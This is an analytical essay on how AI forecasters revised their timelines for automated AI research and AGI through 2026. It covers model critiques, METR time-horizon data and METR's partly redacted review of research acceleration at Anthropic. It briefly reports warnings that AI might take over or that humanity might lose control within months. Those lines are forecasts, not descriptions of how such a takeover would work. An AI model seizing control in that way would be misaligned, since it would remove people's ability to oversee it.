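| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | faster progress in AI coding |

| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | first recorded figure |
| July 2022 | 2050 | surprising scores on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | unsure; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | unsure; partly people with shorter timelines |
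| December 2024 | 2032 | early versions of the first model, and scores on AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | the first model as published |
| July 2025 | 2033 | corrections to the model, and a METR study of programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | early results from the rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | faster progress in AI coding |

The April 2026 figures are the January figures shifted by about a year and a half, the change the AI Futures Project reported. The early figures need more caution, because Kokotajlo's first two are guesses, his November 2020 figure was for the point of no return, and Lifland's first two were for transformative AI.

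The largest revisions have the weakest explanations. Kokotajlo cut twenty years from his median during 2020 and left no recorded reason. GPT-3 is an obvious candidate, because it came out between the two forecasts and he later compared its lesson to AlphaGo Zero's. Cotra's draft report also appeared that autumn. Either could have changed his forecast, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

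Some of those twenty years may not reflect a change of mind, since the point of no return could come before AGI. But by August 2021 his median AI timeline was 2029, so he probably did change his mind about most of them. The change also needed less evidence than it seems. In early 2020 he gave human-level AI a 40% chance by 2040. If he gave it a 25% chance by 2030, raising that to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as Cotra's revision for 2036.

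Lifland can't fully remember why he made his largest revision, from 2050 to 2038. Since December 2024, neither man has moved his median by more than about three years at a time, and both have explained their revisions much more fully.

### The curve in the first model

Lifland and Jurkovic had built a model to go with *AI 2027* that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is roughly an AI that programs as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, and that the company can run in many copies. One version started from an assumed METR 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which would first double in 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that later doublings would take equally long (exponential growth), a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last (superexponential growth), and a 10% chance of slower growth.

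In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which worked out what the second assumption implies. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The total time never exceeds 10T, or 45 months, however many doublings there are, so on this curve AI reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years from any starting point. A Reddit user changed the model's starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median forecast for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

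The curve also means that other disagreements have little effect on the forecast date. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. At 2,000 working hours a year, the curve reaches the 1.5-month horizon after about 29 months and the 10-year horizon after about 37. This 80-fold disagreement therefore changes the date by only eight months, compared with about 28 months if growth is exponential. The date depended heavily on the 10%, and titotal objected that the model included no uncertainty about this number and that there was little justification for it. METR had found faster growth since 2024, but that could have been a one-time gain from a new kind of training.

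One of the model's arguments for superexponential growth was that companies had started releasing AI systems sooner after finishing them. But titotal showed that this counts against superexponential growth, because older systems were ready earlier than their release dates suggest, so measuring by release date makes progress look faster than it is. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

Lifland replied to the critique for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and admitted that a graph they had shared online didn't show the model's typical path, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also argued that publishing a flawed model was worthwhile because it showed their reasoning and gave others something to improve. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, by a third party, welcomed the substance of titotal's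 work but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

Lifland defends the curve mainly by arguing that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also thinks that someone who can do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, while going from one minute to five takes many. This is a good argument that growth will become superexponential at some point, but it doesn't show that the change had begun by 2025 or how strong it would be. In the interview, Lifland called the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations.

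At first he didn't expect the critique to move his median much, but he later said the resulting changes might. In July he moved it from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the model and new evidence from a METR experiment, in which programmers working on open-source software took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. He didn't say how much each contributed.

### The jump that didn't come

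Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August 2025, the day after talking with Greenblatt. He recommended Greenblatt's written reasons, which appear in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought AI might improve very quickly that year, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got much larger training runs to work. This could have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by August. AI didn't reach 8 hours, and GPT-5 was not a very large jump.

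The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the whole record. Greenblatt lengthened his timeline despite this above-average progress because he had thought there was a real chance it would be even faster. He also suspected that most of the gain came from a single jump around the release of OpenAI's o3 model.

He was forecasting the full automation of AI research and development. He lowered his probability of this by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 against, and the second to only 1.2. If AI research isn't automated by the start of 2029, his old forecasts imply a 33% chance that it will be in the next four years, and his new ones imply 35%. The revision reduced the chance he gave to a sudden breakthrough and left the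 rest of his forecast nearly unchanged.

Greenblatt based the 15% on several estimates. He expected the time horizon to double every 170 days, so AI would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks in about four years. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days on average, and he gave that a 25% chance. AI would then have to learn to do all research engineering, which he thought would take about two more years, and then the rest of AI research, which might take another 3 to 18 months. Kokotajlo agreed with much of this but gave about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would double the average pace before AI reached month-long tasks. Greenblatt gave it 10% or 15%.

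A reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, GPT-5. He answered that most of the update came from what he had gradually learned that year, and that GPT-5's release was just an occasion to write it up.

### Rebuilding the model

At the end of December the group replaced its model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the new one, which links the time horizon to "effective compute" instead of the calendar. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. In this model, the time horizon grows more slowly if investment slows and faster if AI speeds up AI research.

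The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. In the second, AI gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. This may lead to superintelligence within months, or it may stall until companies have more computing power.

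With Lifland's best guesses, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the superexponential version of the old model to December 2031. The group divided up the five years:

| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Research limited by computing power for experiments as well as by labour | about 1 year |
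| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |

The first line includes the clearest mistake, which was the old model's unstated assumption that software progress never gets harder. If AI made researchers permanently twice as productive, the model had algorithms improving twice as fast forever. But the easier improvements run out, so each further gain takes more work. The old model also assumed, partly because of a bug, that AI would help a lot well before it could do all the coding.

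Only 0.6 years of the five-year delay clearly came from a new result, which was that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old estimates implied. Even that figure left out a good result for Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. Industry news may have influenced the projections of computing power and staff, but most of the delay would have appeared in April if the group had built the model correctly.

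The repairs moved Lifland's own forecast only about half as far as they moved the model's. In April the old model's median was December 2028, but his was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. By December his date for Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was mid-2032. He was right to choose a later date than the old model's if he expected it to be too early, but he didn't allow enough for its errors. He adjusted the new model's date less, from late 2030 to mid-2032, because his team had tested it better.

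The causes of Kokotajlo's change are harder to separate. His forecast had already moved to 2030 in November, when he said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In December he still felt intuitively that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly followed the model instead and said this was why his timeline had lengthened. He also widened his distribution, giving a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

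titotal's main objection still applied to the new model. Lifland now put about 90% probability on superexponential growth, and although he let its strength vary widely, he still set it mostly by judgement. To keep the answer he wanted from influencing him, he wrote down how much harder he thought some task lengths were than others before fitting the curve, which guards against bias but adds no data. When Kokotajlo made the growth exponential and kept his other settings, the model's date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Another user who tried this on the group's website got 2042.

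METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized the new model for having 33 parameters, which make it harder to understand and easier to fit to noise. METR's alternative has 8 parameters and forecasts a different milestone, but its date is close to Lifland's for the Automated Coder, so the extra detail doesn't seem to determine how early or late the forecast is.

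### Scoring the scenario

*AI 2027* contained many dated predictions, so its authors could forecast without relying on either model. They could measure how fast real progress was going relative to the scenario and assume that this pace would continue. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put that pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality |
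|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench scores had risen 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the predicted 13. Time horizons were on schedule, at 1.04 times the expected pace, when compared with a typical path from the old model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the group had originally shared, which contained an error. Most of the qualitative predictions had held up, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, though the race between companies was closer than in the story.

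The lowest score was for uplift in AI software research, at 17%. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, this mostly reflects a revised estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, not of how fast that help was growing. The scenario's estimate for that period predated METR's study of programmers and was too high. The grading therefore reflects corrections to earlier estimates as well as actual events, since lowering the starting point makes progress look slow.

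The 65% also depends on the group's choice to average across categories. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At a pace p, that happens at

2025.25 + 1.75 / p,

which for p = 0.65 is late 2027. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusted this to mid-2028. That was earlier than either man's median at the time. The method can catch a forecaster who is drifting away from the evidence, but it assumes that the later and stranger parts of the story will run at the speed of the first nine months.

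### The reversal of April 2026

In April Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project had switched to a new version of METR's tests, which showed a faster trend, and had added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The group had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from 3 years to 1 year.

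A plain exponential extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. The best 80% time horizon in METR's tests that April was 1.5 hours. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching 3 years takes about 12 doublings, and reaching 1 year takes 10.4:

- 12 doublings at 5.5 months each take 66 months.
- 12 doublings at 4 months each take 48 months.
- 10.4 doublings at 4 months each take about 42 months.

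The faster doubling brings the date forward by 18 months, and the lower requirement by only 6 more. The real model gives earlier dates than this calculation because its doublings speed up. Lifland's case also suggests that the faster doubling had the larger effect, since his median moved as far as Kokotajlo's even though the group attributes the lower requirement only to Kokotajlo.

This revision therefore resulted much more from new events than the last one did. The switch to METR's new tests is a partial exception because it also changed the measured trend for older models. Apart from test results, revenue from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

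Kokotajlo had also written beforehand, in December, that he would shorten his timeline if time horizons kept growing at their current pace, though he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. He mentioned private information and said he expected to move somewhat earlier once he knew more, but he left his median unchanged. That violates conservation of expected evidence unless he meant only that he was more likely to move earlier than later.

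Greenblatt changed direction at about the same time. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to somewhat under 30%, with 26% as his closest estimate. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he had found that AI could do enormous programming tasks if it could easily check its own work. It writes tests and keeps changing the program until it passes, which lets it recover from most of its mistakes. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about 20 times.

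In Greenblatt's own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on two large software projects. On a difficult AI research task, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Most AI research is more like that task than the software projects, since checking an idea often takes judgement or an expensive experiment. Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was improving more slowly than its other abilities. He moved his forecast anyway, partly because he hadn't expected AI to manage the large projects so soon, and partly because the result looked like a real case of superexponential growth.

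He gave the same event, by nearly the same deadline, a 25% chance in January 2025, 15% in August and 26% in March 2026. The two changes almost cancel, since his odds fell by a factor of 1.9 and then rose by a factor of 2.0. But by March 2026 there were fourteen fewer months left, so he expected faster progress than he had in January 2025.

### Three methods in August

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, its last before November's, made the medians only slightly earlier. The group had come to think that time horizons had two serious weaknesses as a way to predict the Automated Coder. Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and people disagreed about how superexponential the growth in time horizons would be. The update's main change was therefore to the evidence: it added two other methods and combined all three in a weighted average.

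The method it trusted most extrapolates coding uplift, which Kokotajlo expected to reach about 20 at the Automated Coder. The other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors didn't expect revenue to keep growing that fast, so they assumed it was currently growing five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed the leading company's revenue when it had an Automated Coder.

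One reader objected that uplift might never reveal when a company could do without its programmers. If AI does 95% of the coding and people do the remaining 5%, work can go 20 times as fast but still can't be finished without people. The full model is meant to estimate when AI will be able to do every kind of coding task, but with this method its estimate comes from the same uplift trend.

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said they had done so independently, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, since the methods use different measurements. But each method only estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. All three use the same projection of effective compute growth, so an error in it would move all three dates in the same direction. The same people also chose the inputs. The group admitted that it might have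 leaned towards its existing views without noticing, and that Lifland had seen results from a simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for the full one.

The group also raised its estimate of how fast the world was moving through the *AI 2027* scenario, from about 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of that pace, AI takes over coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Some of the increase came from a scoring change that dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench prediction had fared badly. The group also recorded misses for 2026. In the scenario, China recognizes the importance of AGI and merges its AI projects by the middle of that year, but they saw no sign that it had done either.

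Finally, from August all the group's dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the earlier dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the authors hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly excluded them. The new assumption alone would make the median earlier for any author who had allowed for a slowdown, so it may partly explain the small shift since April.

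## METR's report on Anthropic and the revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's next revision was much larger. In November Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that could take over AI research from people, from about 2030 to 2027. SAR comes after the Automated Coder and before TED-AI. His biggest reason was a report METR published on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Several other forecasters responded to the same report, although Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

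### What METR measured

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trained its models, staff numbers and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether something would soon slow progress.

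The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made the progress that used to take it about 23 months, or between 18 and 34 months given that interval.

Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple had been 1.3 or 3.

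The result depends heavily on models the public can't use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

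A forecaster needs to know whether the index jumped once or began rising at a faster rate. Suppose it normally rises by 15 points a year. A single jump of 13.5 points would bring one year's growth to 28.5 points, 1.9 times the usual amount, and the index would rise by only 15 points the following year. If the underlying rate has changed, the index will rise by another 28.5 points the following year.

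### From a faster pace to AI's share of it

Anthropic could have sped up because it had more computing power, more researchers, better ideas or more help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, guessing about 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

AI's own effect is therefore smaller than the headline figure. If progress is now a times as fast as before, and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, then AI multiplies the pace by

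a / [1 + (1 − s)(a − 1)].

With a = 2 and s = 0.8, this is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, it is about 1.3. With the share at 80%, METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 give a range from 1.2, a useful boost, to 2.1, which would mean that AI already contributes more to progress than everything else combined.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. In informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and making an employee faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

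Both figures could still be true. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they finish in about half the time:

0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50.

The polls don't support the 5-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in August in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4 in April, and a rise from 4 to 12 in six months means that uplift minus one doubled about every 3.2 months. That is close to the 3.5 months Kokotajlo had calculated from the earlier surveys. The polls had different respondents and a different method, so they can't show that deferring was a mistake.

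METR also looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence that any of these would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of them had changed several times during the assessment, and it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic removed, and its reply

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't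 discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

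Anthropic had already published estimates close to METR's. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's tests, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR and Anthropic disagreed more about the summer. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models in August, and METR reviewed both the public version and a private one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought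 they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Who moved, and how far

Few of the people who responded gave an old and a new figure for the same event:

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | SAR: median about 2030 | SAR: median 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI: medians of about mid-2029 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2033 (Lifland) in April | TED-AI: 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
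| Christiano | Transformative AI: 25% chance by 2040, when he made the Olympiad bet | AI could take over within 6–12 months |
| Cotra | AI that can do remote jobs: median about 7 years away in January 2025 | Anthropic appears to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold |

The AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In statements that Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland and Kokotajlo said that if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In February, the group had judged AI's help with research to be the part of the scenario furthest behind schedule. The group had expected benchmark trends and other measures to slow down if they changed at all, and Kokotajlo had given the kind of acceleration that occurred about a 4% chance.

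METR's headline figure can't explain all of Lifland's revision. In November 2026, his old date for SAR was three to four years away. Doubling the pace of progress would halve the wait and put SAR in the second half of 2028. The actual effect is smaller, because his earlier forecast already assumed that AI would speed up research before SAR. To reach 2027, he must also expect the pace to keep rising, or think that less progress is needed than he used to. The group extrapolated the data in several ways, and all of them showed further acceleration. METR's support for this is mainly that it didn't find a bottleneck. It had little confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic removed the supporting analysis.

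Christiano had defended gradual change in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. In three days of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he now predicted very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause until AI could be made much safer. He also warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. "Might" could mean a 10% chance or a 50% chance, so the warning can't be compared with his earlier 25% for transformative AI by 2040. A takeover is also a different event, although it would require very capable AI.

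Lifland's warning is also ambiguous. He was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of human influence.

Cotra now works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work. She gave no forecast date, but from her reading of their report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already passed the policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. This matters more for her forecast than for most people's, because since 2022 she has thought that automating AI research could be enough to make AI transformative.

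Patel had made a well-known case for longer timelines in June 2025, arguing that language models can't learn on the job. A new employee becomes valuable over months of practice and correction, but a model starts each session with the same abilities, and the user can do little except rewrite the instructions. He gave even odds on AI handling a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on it learning a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

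Mowshowitz includes Patel among the people who shortened their timelines after METR's report. The report doesn't directly answer Patel's objection, because an assistant can double the speed of research without learning anything from the person it assists. But if on-the-job learning is a research problem, researchers who work twice as fast should solve it sooner.

Lifland and Kokotajlo named METR's report as their biggest source, and Cotra was commenting on it, so their reactions shouldn't count as separate evidence of how fast AI is improving.

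### Had forecasters ignored what they already knew?

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought most of them came months late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling the public that AI was speeding up their research, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. He argued that anyone who made a major revision in November had made a mistake earlier.

Much in the public record supports him. Anthropic's system cards had reported 1.5 and then 1.7 before METR reported 1.9. In October, Mowshowitz's *AI #190* described forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, as "moving into" 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the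 year.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had made the argument in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, then used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research as a whole. Every model Kwa (2026) tried implied that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

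But forecasters also had good reasons to discount the companies' claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, because of how Anthropic had framed the questions, and because METR had earlier found that people are bad at judging AI's effect on their own work.

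Estimates from outside the companies were also much lower than the staff's. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. After the announcement, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, but its author wrote that believing this was true would radically shorten his timelines.

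METR's report only partly met that condition. A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show that employees were four times as productive in April, although it makes a large effect more believable.

Some forecasters had discounted the companies' claims too heavily. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Greenblatt was forecasting AI's effect on progress, his range was well below the factor of about 1.7 that METR's best guesses imply. His forecast would be almost right only if AI accounts for about half of the acceleration, or if the total acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. Greenblatt had also privately given Kokotajlo a factor of 1.7 for AI research by August, so either he had already changed his mind or the two figures measure different things.

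Believing the companies wouldn't have been a reliable rule either, because their statements conflicted. Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups far larger than METR's estimate of the change in progress, while the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest against people who had read the system cards and still thought a figure near 2 was very unlikely. For people who had been unsure whether to trust the system cards, an outside review that confirmed them was new evidence.

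### The case for moving less

The most direct evidence against a dramatic revision comes from other companies. Naam compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. He found the gap was widening. He used little data from Anthropic because the company hadn't released anything as detailed, so his results don't contradict METR's measurements at Anthropic.

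Both could be right. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which are easy to score, and acknowledged that this might exaggerate the real improvement. AI companies can also train models more easily on tasks they can score. If AI is mainly helping Anthropic build models that do better on such tasks, those models may speed up the messier parts of research much less, and the acceleration could fade.

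METR's comparison period is another weak point. METR acknowledged that progress in 2023–2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. By the spring of 2026, Epoch AI had found signs of acceleration in three of four public measures. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were improving two to three times as fast.

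METR's comparison period began in March 2024, before companies released the first reasoning models. Suppose progress followed a slow trend for half of that period and a trend twice as fast for the other half. The average pace would be 1.5 times the slow one, so staying on the fast trend afterwards would look like an acceleration of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3. If the fast trend were three times as fast as the slow one, the apparent acceleration would be 1.5. The switch to reasoning models could therefore account for a good part of METR's figure, though probably not all of it, and AI help would account for less than 80%.

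The redactions make these alternatives harder to test. titotal could find flaws in Lifland and Jurkovic's first model because they had published it, but outsiders can't check evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently.

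A reader can still learn from a conclusion without seeing the evidence, but then the size of the revision depends on how often such a reviewer would reach that conclusion by mistake. Suppose a reader had given only a 4% chance to a real doubling in the pace of progress. If METR would report a doubling 90% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the report raises the reader's probability to

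(0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 27%.

If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, the answer is 65%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two readers with the same starting beliefs could reasonably respond very differently. A reader who trusts METR's judgement would think the doubling was probably real, while one with moderate doubts would still think it probably wasn't.

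There are good reasons to put METR's error rate towards the lower end. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models. It criticized Anthropic's reasoning in both May and November, and the result surprised its own team. Anthropic's motives are harder to assess. The company invited METR in, withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors might welcome signs of rapid progress but also worry about the danger, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

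Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is plausible for the speed of progress, because Anthropic said it was hiding information that could help its competitors, most obviously methods that work well. It is less clear for the future, because knowing which approaches are about to stop working would also help competitors. The missing analysis of bottlenecks could therefore contain reasons to expect a slowdown as well as reasons not to.

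### What was new to someone who believed the companies

How much the 1.9 should change a forecast depends on the pace the reader already believed in. Suppose that a milestone requires four more years of progress at the old rate, and that the pace stays constant from now on:

| Pace believed beforehand | Expected wait beforehand | Wait at a pace of 1.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48 months | 25 months | 23 months earlier |
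| 1.3 | 37 months | 25 months | 12 months earlier |
| 1.5 | 32 months | 25 months | 7 months earlier |
| 1.7 | 28 months | 25 months | 3 months earlier |

Someone who had accepted the 1.7 figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card should therefore have changed their forecast by only about three months in response to the measured pace. That change is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's confidence interval for the wait runs from 17 to 32 months. Someone who had believed the staff's much larger estimates might even have moved their forecast later.

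If such a reader had believed that progress was faster but had attributed it to reasoning models or a lucky year, METR's estimate that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration should still make them more confident that it will continue. An outside review also reduces the chance that Anthropic was fooling itself. But if they already accepted both the pace and the cause, the only large question left was how much faster progress would become, and METR was least confident in its answer to that question.

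Mowshowitz was one such reader, and he changed his forecast only slightly. He now gives SAR somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His forecast is a little later than those of the AI Futures Project. He criticizes the project's forecasters for revising too late, and worries that some people have since revised too much.

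## Whether the revisions were justified

Mowshowitz accused other forecasters of revising too late and worried that some had then revised too much. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check either criticism against its actual date. But a forecaster's record may still show whether they respond sensibly to evidence, and their shorter-range forecasts have started to come true or fail.

| Forecaster | Trigger | Milestone | Direction | Size | Type of cause |
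|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | AlphaGo; more money and talent | AGI before 2035 | Earlier | "Moderately higher" probability | Result, investment |
| Cotra, 2022 | Automating AI research might be enough | Transformative AI | Earlier | Median from 2050 to 2040 | Mostly argument |
| Barnett, 2022 | ChatGPT; his own model | Transformative AI | Earlier | Unknown; new median 2047 | Result, model, other people's views |
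| Hinton, 2023 | Chatbots; how digital copies share learning | General-purpose AI | Earlier | From 20–50 years away to 20 or less | Result, argument |
| Bengio, 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Superhuman AI | Earlier | From 20–100 years away to 5–20 | Result |
| Irpan, 2024 | Scaling kept working | AGI | Earlier | 10% date from 2035 to 2028; median unchanged | Result |
| Erdil, January 2025 | OpenAI's revenue | AI that can do remote jobs | Earlier | From 40 years away to 30 | Result, raised in conversation |
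| Lifland, July to November 2025 | Repairs to his model; a METR study of programmers | AGI | Later | Median from 2031 to 2035 | Mostly correction |
| Kokotajlo, August 2025 | Talk with Greenblatt | AGI | Later | Median from 2028 to end of 2029 | Another forecaster's reasons |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | No big jump in 2025 | Fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 | Later | From 25% to 15% | Missing result |
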